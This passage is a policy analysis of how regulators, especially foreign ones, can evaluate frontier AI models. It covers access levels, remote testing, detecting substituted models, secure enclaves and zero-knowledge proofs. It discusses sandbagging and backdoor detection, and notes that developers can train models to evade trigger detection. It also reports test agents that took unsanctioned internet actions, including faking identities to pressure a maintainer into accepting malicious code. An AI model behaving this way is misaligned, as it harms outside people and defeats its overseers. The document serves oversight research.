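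The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0 per cent using the most successful tool. That tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Tools that read or altered the target's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best black-box tools. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that were hardest to investigate.

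The most successful tool exposes no model internals, but a regulator may still need special permission to use it because many commercial services accept only conversations. The result also depends on the agent, which often used its tools badly. A more capable agent might get more out of the white-box tools.

Models that deliberately do badly in tests are harder to evaluate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that black-box tests missed such models, examining their internals helped somewhat, and brief fine-tuning brought out their full ability.

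### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. To measure how much each resource helps, they varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

In one task, the probe had to spot lies told by four open-weight language models. The score is the chance that the probe finds a randomly chosen lie more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average results were:

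- 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers: 0.90
- 100 transcripts, one internal layer: 0.92
- 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer: 0.98

With the larger set of transcripts, seeing one layer reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Each further layer reduced it by an average of one percentage point or less.

Access to the model's internals mattered much less in a test for unfairness. The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. That access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Both averages come from the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs.

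The remaining task comes closest to a foreign regulator's position. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect this. A probe with access only to the model's predictions scored 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Access to the model's internals raised the average to about 0.69, which is still weak. Similarly, a regulator that tests a model over a network can't tell from the replies alone whether they come from the right model, though a secure enclave is one way to check.

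These numbers wouldn't apply directly to a frontier model. Two of the tasks used tiny models, and in the third, the models had been told to lie. On other kinds of lie, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes lowered the score. The finding that the value of access varies with the question is better supported.

That helps settle a disagreement with Charnock and colleagues, who doubt that one part of access can replace another. They point out that a hidden trigger is very hard to find from outside, even for someone with the whole training dataset. Extra queries can make up for a lack of access to the model's internals when the outputs contain the answer, as in the fairness test, but not when the developer has disguised it.

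A regulator that asks for deep access should have to name the test that needs it. Such access is sometimes necessary, because some deception was invisible from outside the model. But in the lie detection task, one layer gave nearly all the benefit of seeing them all, so a request for every level of access that employees have would need some other justification. If a regulator asks for everything and can't explain what it would do with it, a developer could fairly complain that it is asking out of habit.

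### How sure the regulator needs to be

Two regulators might ask the same question but need different degrees of confidence in the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which depend largely on how much the auditor is willing to trust the company.

| Assurance level | Length | Access to the model | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts, replies and word probabilities, with safety filters on or off | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
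| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All internals | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All internals, with checks on the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

Auditors also get more access to the company at higher levels, from a few documents and interviews at level 1 to short-notice inspections at level 4. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels out of reach. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

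An allied regulator that can fine a company for lying might settle for level 2, but Brundage and colleagues think level 4 may be necessary to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. A rival state needs the deepest access because it trusts the developer least, but it is also the state the developer least wants to give that access to.

### Three questions about one model

The European regulator in the earlier example is evaluating a US model that may be able to break into company networks unaided. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the model can help with a cyberattack, whether someone has trained it to hide a behaviour, and whether the developer has secured the weights properly.

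For the cyberattack, the regulator can start with black-box access to a version without safeguards. If the model breaks into a simulated network, the regulator has its answer. Failure is harder to interpret. Suppose that the model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, an invented figure:

- Chance of at least one success in 5 attempts: 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent
- Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent

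More time and computing power would help here without exposing more of the model's internals. If the model still failed, the regulator could ask to fine-tune it briefly, in case it was holding back. So black-box access may be enough to establish that the model is dangerous, but the regulator needs grey-box access to conclude with confidence that it is safe.

Finding hidden behaviour requires more access. A model might write secure software for everyone except users who type a secret phrase. One model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and parts of words), which can form about 119 trillion three-token phrases. Trying them all at a million queries a day would take about 325,000 years. The paper's method often finds part of such a phrase in the weights, without running the model.

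But a developer that knows the method can train the model to defeat it without weakening the hidden behaviour. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) had mixed results with a related approach. A language model reviewing a summary of the changed weights found a hidden trigger when training had adjusted all of a small model's weights, but not when training had adjusted a small add-on instead.

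For this reason, *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. The regulator would then need access to the model's internals and some of the developer's most valuable process knowledge, though it could examine both on the developer's machines.

The regulator may not need access to the model to check whether its weights are secure. It needs to know where the copies are, who can open them and what has left the servers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read security documents, interview staff and see the findings of specialists hired to break in. Those specialists could put a dummy file of the same size beside the weights and try to extract it.

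This takes a good deal of access to the company, however. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to catch basic failures of security controls only from Level 2 up. Answers about security are sensitive, so even an allied regulator might do better to read them at the developer's offices than to take copies away. A rival state's regulator would be asking how the developer keeps out that state's own spies, so the developer could reasonably refuse to answer and instead offer a certificate from an auditor that both sides trust.

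## Remote evaluation through an interface the developer runs

The European regulator in the earlier example can test the model from its own offices while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Researchers call this remote evaluation.

### How a remote test works

The two sides first agree which version of the model the regulator will test, for how long and for what purpose, or the Commission sets these terms in a decision. The developer then gives each tester an account and a secret key, which the tester's software sends with every request. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing two precautions from other industries: accounts that expire on an agreed date, and permissions limited to what the tester's job requires.

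The requests go to a dedicated endpoint, an address on the developer's servers that ordinary customers can't use. The developer can use it to give testers access it would never sell. In 2025 OpenAI let Britain's AISI test its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received, including unreleased safeguards, the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week.

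Developers also frequently give American testers at CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A developer is unlikely to offer such a model to a rival country's regulator, because the rival could use it to carry out real attacks.

A rate limit sets how many requests a tester can send in a given time. Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits on commercial services can be too low for testers, who must repeat tasks many times to get statistically reliable results.

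The regulator runs the rest of the test on its own machines and exchanges only text with the developer. To see whether the model can attack a network, the regulator's staff build a simulated one and connect it to the model with scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model the task, and the model replies with a command, perhaps one that lists the computers on the network. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to a record of the exchange and sends the record back for the model to choose its next command. This continues until the model succeeds or uses up its budget of tokens.

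The result of an evaluation depends on the quality of the scaffolding and the token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated attacks when the scaffolding condensed the record as it grew, keeping what the model still needed. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in one evaluation, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the limit. A regulator with poor scaffolding or too little money for tokens could therefore clear a dangerous model.

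The accounts expire when the work ends. The regulator keeps its transcripts, but if the developer disputes the findings, the regulator can't repeat a test unless the developer keeps that version of the model available.

### What AISI found in Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 are the best public example of what a foreign government can learn without holding a model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

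In the shorter tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI ran the harder challenges five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The longer test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI later used to compare open and closed models. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the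 failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so by a standard calculation three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. This hardly affects the main finding, since a single complete attack shows that the model can carry one out.

However, the simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This uncertainty came from the design of the simulation, which AISI could improve without deeper access to the model.

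A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The model's name had not changed, so a regulator relying on the April results in June would have underestimated the model its developer was then supplying.

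### Which model is answering

Even an honest developer can give a regulator the wrong version of a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during the 20 working days before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final candidates for launch. Testing the final candidate reduces this risk, but the regulator must still trust the developer's assurance that customers will get the same model.

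Researchers have mostly studied deliberate substitution as commercial fraud, in which a company advertises an expensive model and serves a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to detect it. Software trained to recognise a model by its writing scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when distinguishing the original models from compressed copies. A statistical comparison of outputs worked better on a larger model, but it too fell to roughly chance when the provider sent only a fifth of the queries to the compressed copy.

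The probabilities a model gives to possible next words are much harder to imitate. But to use them, the tester needs a reference copy of the genuine model, which a regulator testing remotely doesn't have.

Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises likely test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. A developer with something to hide would instead send the regulator's questions to a safer model than the one its customers use. The dedicated endpoint makes this easy because the developer knows that every question sent there is part of a test.

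The regulator can partly protect itself by sending the same questions to the public service from ordinary accounts and comparing the answers. But honest developers often change a model's settings, and existing tests can mistake such a change for a different model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the six methods it examined wrongly flagged an honest provider every time the provider ran one model with its reasoning switched off. The paper's own method requires a list of the settings the provider may use, and flags the provider only if none of them explains the answers.

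In trials covering 44 models, the method had, on average, a 99 per cent chance of rating a randomly chosen substitute as more suspicious than an honest service. The chance fell to 88 per cent when the substitute was a blend of the claimed model and a closely related one.

Lu and colleagues list regulators among the possible users of their method. For a closed model, the method takes its reference answers from the developer's own service, so it is better suited to catching a dishonest reseller than a dishonest developer. A regulator could use it to compare the test endpoint with the public service, but this does not work for an unreleased model, which has no public service. A version without safeguards should also give different answers from the public service, even if the developer is honest.

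An ally that can fine a company for lying may find this tolerable. A rival state trying to verify an agreement would have little reason to believe that it was questioning the model it feared. Cai and colleagues consider secure enclaves the most robust remedy, though these depend on the developer's cooperation.

### What the questions give away

The developer can read the regulator's prompts on its servers, along with everything the scaffolding adds to the record. An attentive reader could infer what the government fears from a long series of questions about one pathogen or one make of industrial controller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside testing particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. Questions in those areas may themselves contain secrets.

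An AI agent can also discover information the testers never meant to reveal. AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a test environment separated from its other systems. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred an operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In a remote test, the developer's servers would also receive these discoveries as part of the record.

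If the developer keeps the test questions and later trains a model on them, future results become unreliable. Suppose that a model can solve 40 of a regulator's 100 hacking tasks. Its developer then trains the next version on 20 of the tasks, and it learns to solve all of those but is otherwise no better. Its expected score on the same test is now:

20 + (80 × 0.4) = 52

The new version looks more dangerous than it is. A test of safeguards would instead understate the danger, because a model trained to refuse the leaked questions might still answer them when they are reworded.

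A regulator can limit the damage by writing new tasks for each evaluation, and OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. The developer can also promise not to store the questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". The regulator can't check from outside whether the developer keeps this promise.

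CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, which could keep the most sensitive questions off a company's ordinary systems. A foreign government might want the same protection, but running the model in its own classified facility would require having the weights there.

An allied regulator may accept that a US company, and perhaps the US government, will learn from its questions what worries it. A Chinese regulator would probably leave out its most revealing questions, and so would a European regulator testing a closed Chinese model. If the Chinese model is open-weight, the European Commission can avoid the problem by downloading it and testing it in private.

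### Logs and what could replace them

A developer that logs the regulator's requests may notice when someone uses a tester's key from an unfamiliar network, or sends thousands of questions that look more like distillation than testing. The developer would also see from the log what the regulator was investigating and which answers had led to further questions.

Suppose the Commission uses its power to have logging turned off while it tests the US developer's model for a month, and a thief steals a tester's key. The developer's servers would accept the key and answer the thief's questions. If the answers later turned up elsewhere, the company would have no record of which account obtained them. The Commission might keep its own log of requests from its own machines, but that log wouldn't include the thief's requests.

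The order might also give the Commission less privacy than it expects. Its prompts still pass through the developer's machines, and the Commission can't see whether someone there is copying them. A dishonest developer could keep watching, so only a developer that obeyed the order would lose its protection against thieves.

The Commission could avoid some of this with a narrower order, which would stop the developer from recording prompts and replies but let it record times, accounts, network addresses and the amount of text. The developer could still spot a key being used from the wrong place. It would also learn how much the regulator was using the model, but not what the regulator was testing.

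A daily quota needs even less information. AISI's ten attempts at the company network had a combined budget of 1 billion tokens, much of which the model would have read rather than written. If the model wrote a tenth of them (an invented share), and each token took up four bytes:

- Text leaving the developer: 100,000,000 × 4 bytes = 400 megabytes
- Time needed at 40 megabytes a day: 10 days

The regulator could therefore finish a test of this size well within 20 working days under the cap calculated earlier. As the Alpaca example showed, the cap would slow distillation but not prevent it. It would not help against a thief who wanted a model without safeguards to plan a single attack.

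The two sides could also place a full log in escrow. The developer's servers would encrypt each request and reply so that only an independent third party could read them, and the third party would open the log only on agreed grounds, such as evidence of a stolen key. This seems the fairest arrangement for an allied regulator, although investigators would learn only afterwards what a thief had taken. The third party would also hold a collection of transcripts worth stealing, and the Commission might object that its access was still being logged.

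Contracts are a weaker substitute. OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements that treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and they must submit their publications to OpenAI for approval. A regulator could not let the company it was examining approve its findings, and EU law already binds the Commission and its experts to secrecy. A contract might be more useful for restraining the developer, for example by forbidding it to train on the regulator's prompts or show them to the staff who train its models.

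A developer has no good reason to give a rival country's regulator an unlogged connection, because the regulator might be collecting the model's answers for distillation and the developer could not expect to enforce a contract against a foreign state.

### When the test itself does harm

Logs kept by the developer may not be enough to stop a model from attacking outsiders during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July in which AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

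In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The developers' cyber filters were off, the agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and nobody had told them not to use it against real people. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The software developer Simon Willison was less surprised than AISI, and in *Incident Report* (2026)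 he called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters.

The actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. OpenAI learned from AISI on 3 August that its model was involved (OpenAI, 2026). The agents' commands had run on AISI's machines, not on the developers'.

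If a regulator asks the developer to turn off its logging, the regulator becomes solely responsible for monitoring the model. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, along with tighter limits on internet access.

Testers can cut off internet access as a precaution, but they can make mistakes in doing so. Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to run its hacking challenges offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. One target's invented name happened to match that of a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

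OpenAI said in August that it would review how it approves requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how it expects testers to isolate, monitor and stop tests. A developer could reasonably ask even an ally to take such precautions before supplying it with a version without safeguards. The Commission could object to conditions that materially impeded its work, but a firewall around its own simulated network would rarely have that effect.

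## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Remote testing requires the regulator to trust the developer, and handing over the weights requires the developer to trust the regulator. A secure enclave lets both sides put their secrets into a computer that neither can look inside. A cryptographic proof doesn't need special hardware and can show which model produced an answer, but it doesn't hide the regulator's questions from the developer.

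### How an enclave works

An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents the chip encrypts so that even the company operating the machine cannot read them. Without an enclave, a cloud company could read whatever its customers' programs hold in memory. It could also run a different program from the one a customer sent and return false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both.

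The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops.

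Encryption doesn't protect secrets if the program inside the enclave sends them out. Outsiders therefore need to know exactly which software is running, from the firmware that starts the machine to the operating system and the test program. In a process called measurement, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation report.

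A hash shows that the enclave is running a particular program, but not what the program does. To let others check this, the software's developers publish the source code and a reproducible build process, meaning one that always produces exactly the same file. The regulator, or an expert it trusts, can then read the code, build the program and compute the hash that should appear in the report. If anyone has substituted a different program, the hashes won't match, and a single honest expert can expose the substitution by publishing the mismatch.

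The regulator then checks the enclave before sending it anything:

1. It sends a fresh random number, which the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
2. It checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. It compares every hash in the report with the one it expects.
4. If they all match, it encrypts its questions with a public key contained in the report. Only the enclave has the private key that can decrypt them.

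The developer makes the same checks before it sends the weights. If a single hash is wrong, both sides keep their secrets.

Nobody outside the manufacturer can check the lowest layers this way, because the chip's microcode and security firmware are closed-source. Users have to trust Intel or AMD for these layers. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same version, so a cloud company can't use this layer to attack one specific customer.

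### One evaluation from agreement to result

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. Trask and colleagues organise theirs with PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. If the European regulator in the earlier example used it to test the US developer's model, the evaluation would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on the model and the kind of test. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them, and the regulator prepares its questions and scoring code.
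2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. It can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges.
3. Both sides request an attestation report and check it.
4. The developer can supply a mock model, with the same interface as the real one but invented contents. The regulator uses it to write and debug its test.
5. Each side uploads its code and secrets through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves or rejects it.
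7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

The code under review may itself contain trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not sending a message over the network. Each side then knows that the other's hidden code can't leak its secrets, even without knowing what that code computes.

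An enclave could also allow white-box tests, since the regulator's code runs on the same machine as the weights. The code might read the model's activations and report only whether it found signs of a hidden behaviour. The developer would have to review the code, because it could leak parts of the weights through its results, by accident or by design.

### The trials so far

OpenMined ran a first pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AISI. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as the first practical two-organisation test of the enclave in Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to run AI models. Nothing in the pilot was secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions.

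Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving. The pilot didn't hide the model's architecture from the researcher, though a developer of a closed model would normally want it hidden.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge, describes a way for the public to check an audit afterwards. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. Customers can also check that they are using the version that the auditor tested, but only if the developer serves the model from an enclave too. That check would reveal whether a developer had shown the regulator one model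 and sold another.

The team ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. It answered 51.4 per cent of the exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. The enclave probably did little to lower the score, since the compressed model got 52.6 and 48.6 per cent in two runs outside an enclave.

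The main problem was speed. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, while the graphics chip produced 202. The cost per 100,000 tokens was:

- Enclave on an ordinary processor: $5.80
- Similar processor without an enclave: $2.61
- Graphics chip without an enclave: $0.12

The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of the ordinary processor without an enclave. They expected enclaves on graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's own figure for the H100, which is less than 5 per cent extra computing.

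On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first evaluation with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model from Google. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never put to any model. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

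The test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the trial is evidence that two organisations can carry out such an evaluation, but not of how safe the model is. It is still a large advance on a test with GPT-2 and five rows of data, and it involved a foreign government body. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to run evaluations on PySyft.

Size will be a harder problem. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation takes up 2 terabytes. The weights alone would fill 25 H100s, so the enclave would have to span many machines. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. After the 2024 pilot, OpenMined warned that the timing of messages between the chips in such a cluster could reveal details of the model.

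### How far the Gemini trial relied on Google

Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, acknowledge that Google could not rebuild Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts within the project. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them.

Outsiders also couldn't produce identical builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys they don't have. But its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.

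Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google made the model, operated the cloud and confirmed that the cloud was running the right software. The evaluator's prompts are hidden from Google only if Google runs these services honestly and the uninspected code is harmless, but Isaac and colleagues say without qualification that Google cannot see them. The arrangement protects well against test questions accidentally entering the training data, but much less against a developer determined to cheat.

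Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could help contain a model during cybersecurity tests. If the model changed its own weights or test environment, the hashes would no longer match and the enclave would halt. This seems optimistic because the chain of measurements they describe covers software as it loads, so catching a later change would require additional monitoring during the test.

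### Trusting another country's chips and cloud

Even a flawless enclave protects its users only if the chip maker and the cloud company don't collude. When the users are two companies in the same country, this is a fairly safe assumption, because the chip maker and the cloud company would both lose customers if anyone found out. A foreign regulator also has to consider whether the government those two firms answer to might make them collude.

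The chip makers Intel, AMD and Nvidia and the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American. If the European regulator used their chips and cloud services to test a US model, the US government would have jurisdiction over the developer, the chip maker and the cloud company. It might want to know which weaknesses in European power grids the regulator was asking about. A chip maker acting under orders could certify a false key, and the resulting report would look genuine however carefully the regulator checked it.

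It could reduce the risk by renting the enclave from a European cloud company and verifying the reports itself. It would still depend on an American chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can choose which one to believe. This makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe. Suppose that each of three makers' enclaves has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised:

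- Chance that all three give false results: 0.01³, or one in a million
- Chance that at least one leaks the secrets: 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent

The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the failures being unrelated. If one government can give orders to all three makers, the real chance could be much higher.

This is probably tolerable for most of an ally's questions, and better than sending them to the developer in plain text. The regulator could keep its most sensitive questions out of the enclave. A rival state has far less reason to accept an American chip, and a US developer would be very unlikely to put its weights into a Chinese one. Arms inspectors have a similar problem, because both sides have to trust the instruments used to check nuclear warheads.

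The technical tools for verifying an AI treaty between rivals aren't ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. If so, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### Who can touch the machine

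Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, in some cases with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that mislead the processor about where its data is stored or infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory. A successful attacker could read the weights or the test questions. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could also forge attestation reports for software that no enclave was running.

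Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws, and users can refuse to use an enclave that lacks the fix. But a fix can't undo the theft of weights that have already been copied.

The enclave's location therefore matters. If the US developer's weights were in an enclave at the regulator's offices in Brussels, the developer would have to rely on the regulator's guards and staff as well as on the chip. This is safer than sending an ordinary copy, but it still creates a second place to attack. If the enclave were at the developer's offices, the weights would be in no new danger, but the developer's engineers could try to get at the regulator's questions.

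Two allies could use a data centre that belongs to neither side, where both can check the cameras and seals on the machine. A developer shouldn't put an enclave holding its weights on a rival's territory, because the rival's government would have the machine, skilled engineers and as much time as it needed.

### Proofs that need no special chip

A cryptographic proof rests on mathematics instead of a manufacturer's promise. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose that a developer multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and announces the result C. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way would take a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, after the developer has announced C, and test whether

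A(Br) = Cr

This takes only 3 million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in 2 billion for a prime slightly above 2 billion.

The checker in this example needs to see A and B, which a developer of a closed model won't allow. Newer systems remove this need. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer then proves that the committed weights produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns that this statement is true and nothing else about the weights.

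A proof only identifies the model that produced a reply, so a model with a hidden behaviour can still produce valid proofs. A regulator could test the model, then buy replies from the public service as an ordinary customer and ask the developer to prove that those replies came from the same committed weights.

The developer could commit to all its replies, and the regulator could then ask for proofs of a random sample instead of every reply. If a different model had written 10 per cent of the replies, checking 50 would expose this with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent.

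### What proofs cost and leave out

In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). Anthropic and academic partners released a much faster system, FlashProve, in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. This appears to be the largest model with a published proving speed. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that could support the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, but this is a weaker claim than a published speed.

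On one H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The developer commits to the weights once, which takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Per chip, proving takes about 72 times as long as running the model normally, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. That overhead would be prohibitive for every reply of a commercial service but manageable for a few hundred test questions.

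*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competing system and points out that, by default, each FlashProve proof checks only the token the model rates most likely to come next. The proof doesn't check the random choice that commercial services often make among likely tokens. Sable covers the whole reply, including that choice, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open-weight models for now.

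| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
| Part of the reply checked | One token by default | All of it | Random samples of the computation |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Designed to, but the mathematical proof is incomplete |

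The three systems measure ordinary running time differently, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

FlashProve and Sable also prove a slightly different model from the one a developer normally sells. AI chips calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the chip and the number of simultaneous requests. Both systems use exact whole-number arithmetic instead. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two standard tests, Sable's versions of newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so the change may have little effect on ability. However, a developer can't use either system to prove a reply that came from the ordinary version.

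Song, an independent researcher, tries to prove the ordinary version by checking random parts of the computation and allowing for rounding. But at the default setting, a developer could get nearly half the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. A stricter setting requires more samples and more computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks samples, and it takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. However, its proofs contain some of the model's weights, so a developer of a closed model would have to limit how many it shares.

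Proofs about training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters, where the proving step took 131 seconds for a 512-token test passage. A regulator that wanted to verify what data went into a frontier model would need proofs on a vastly larger scale.

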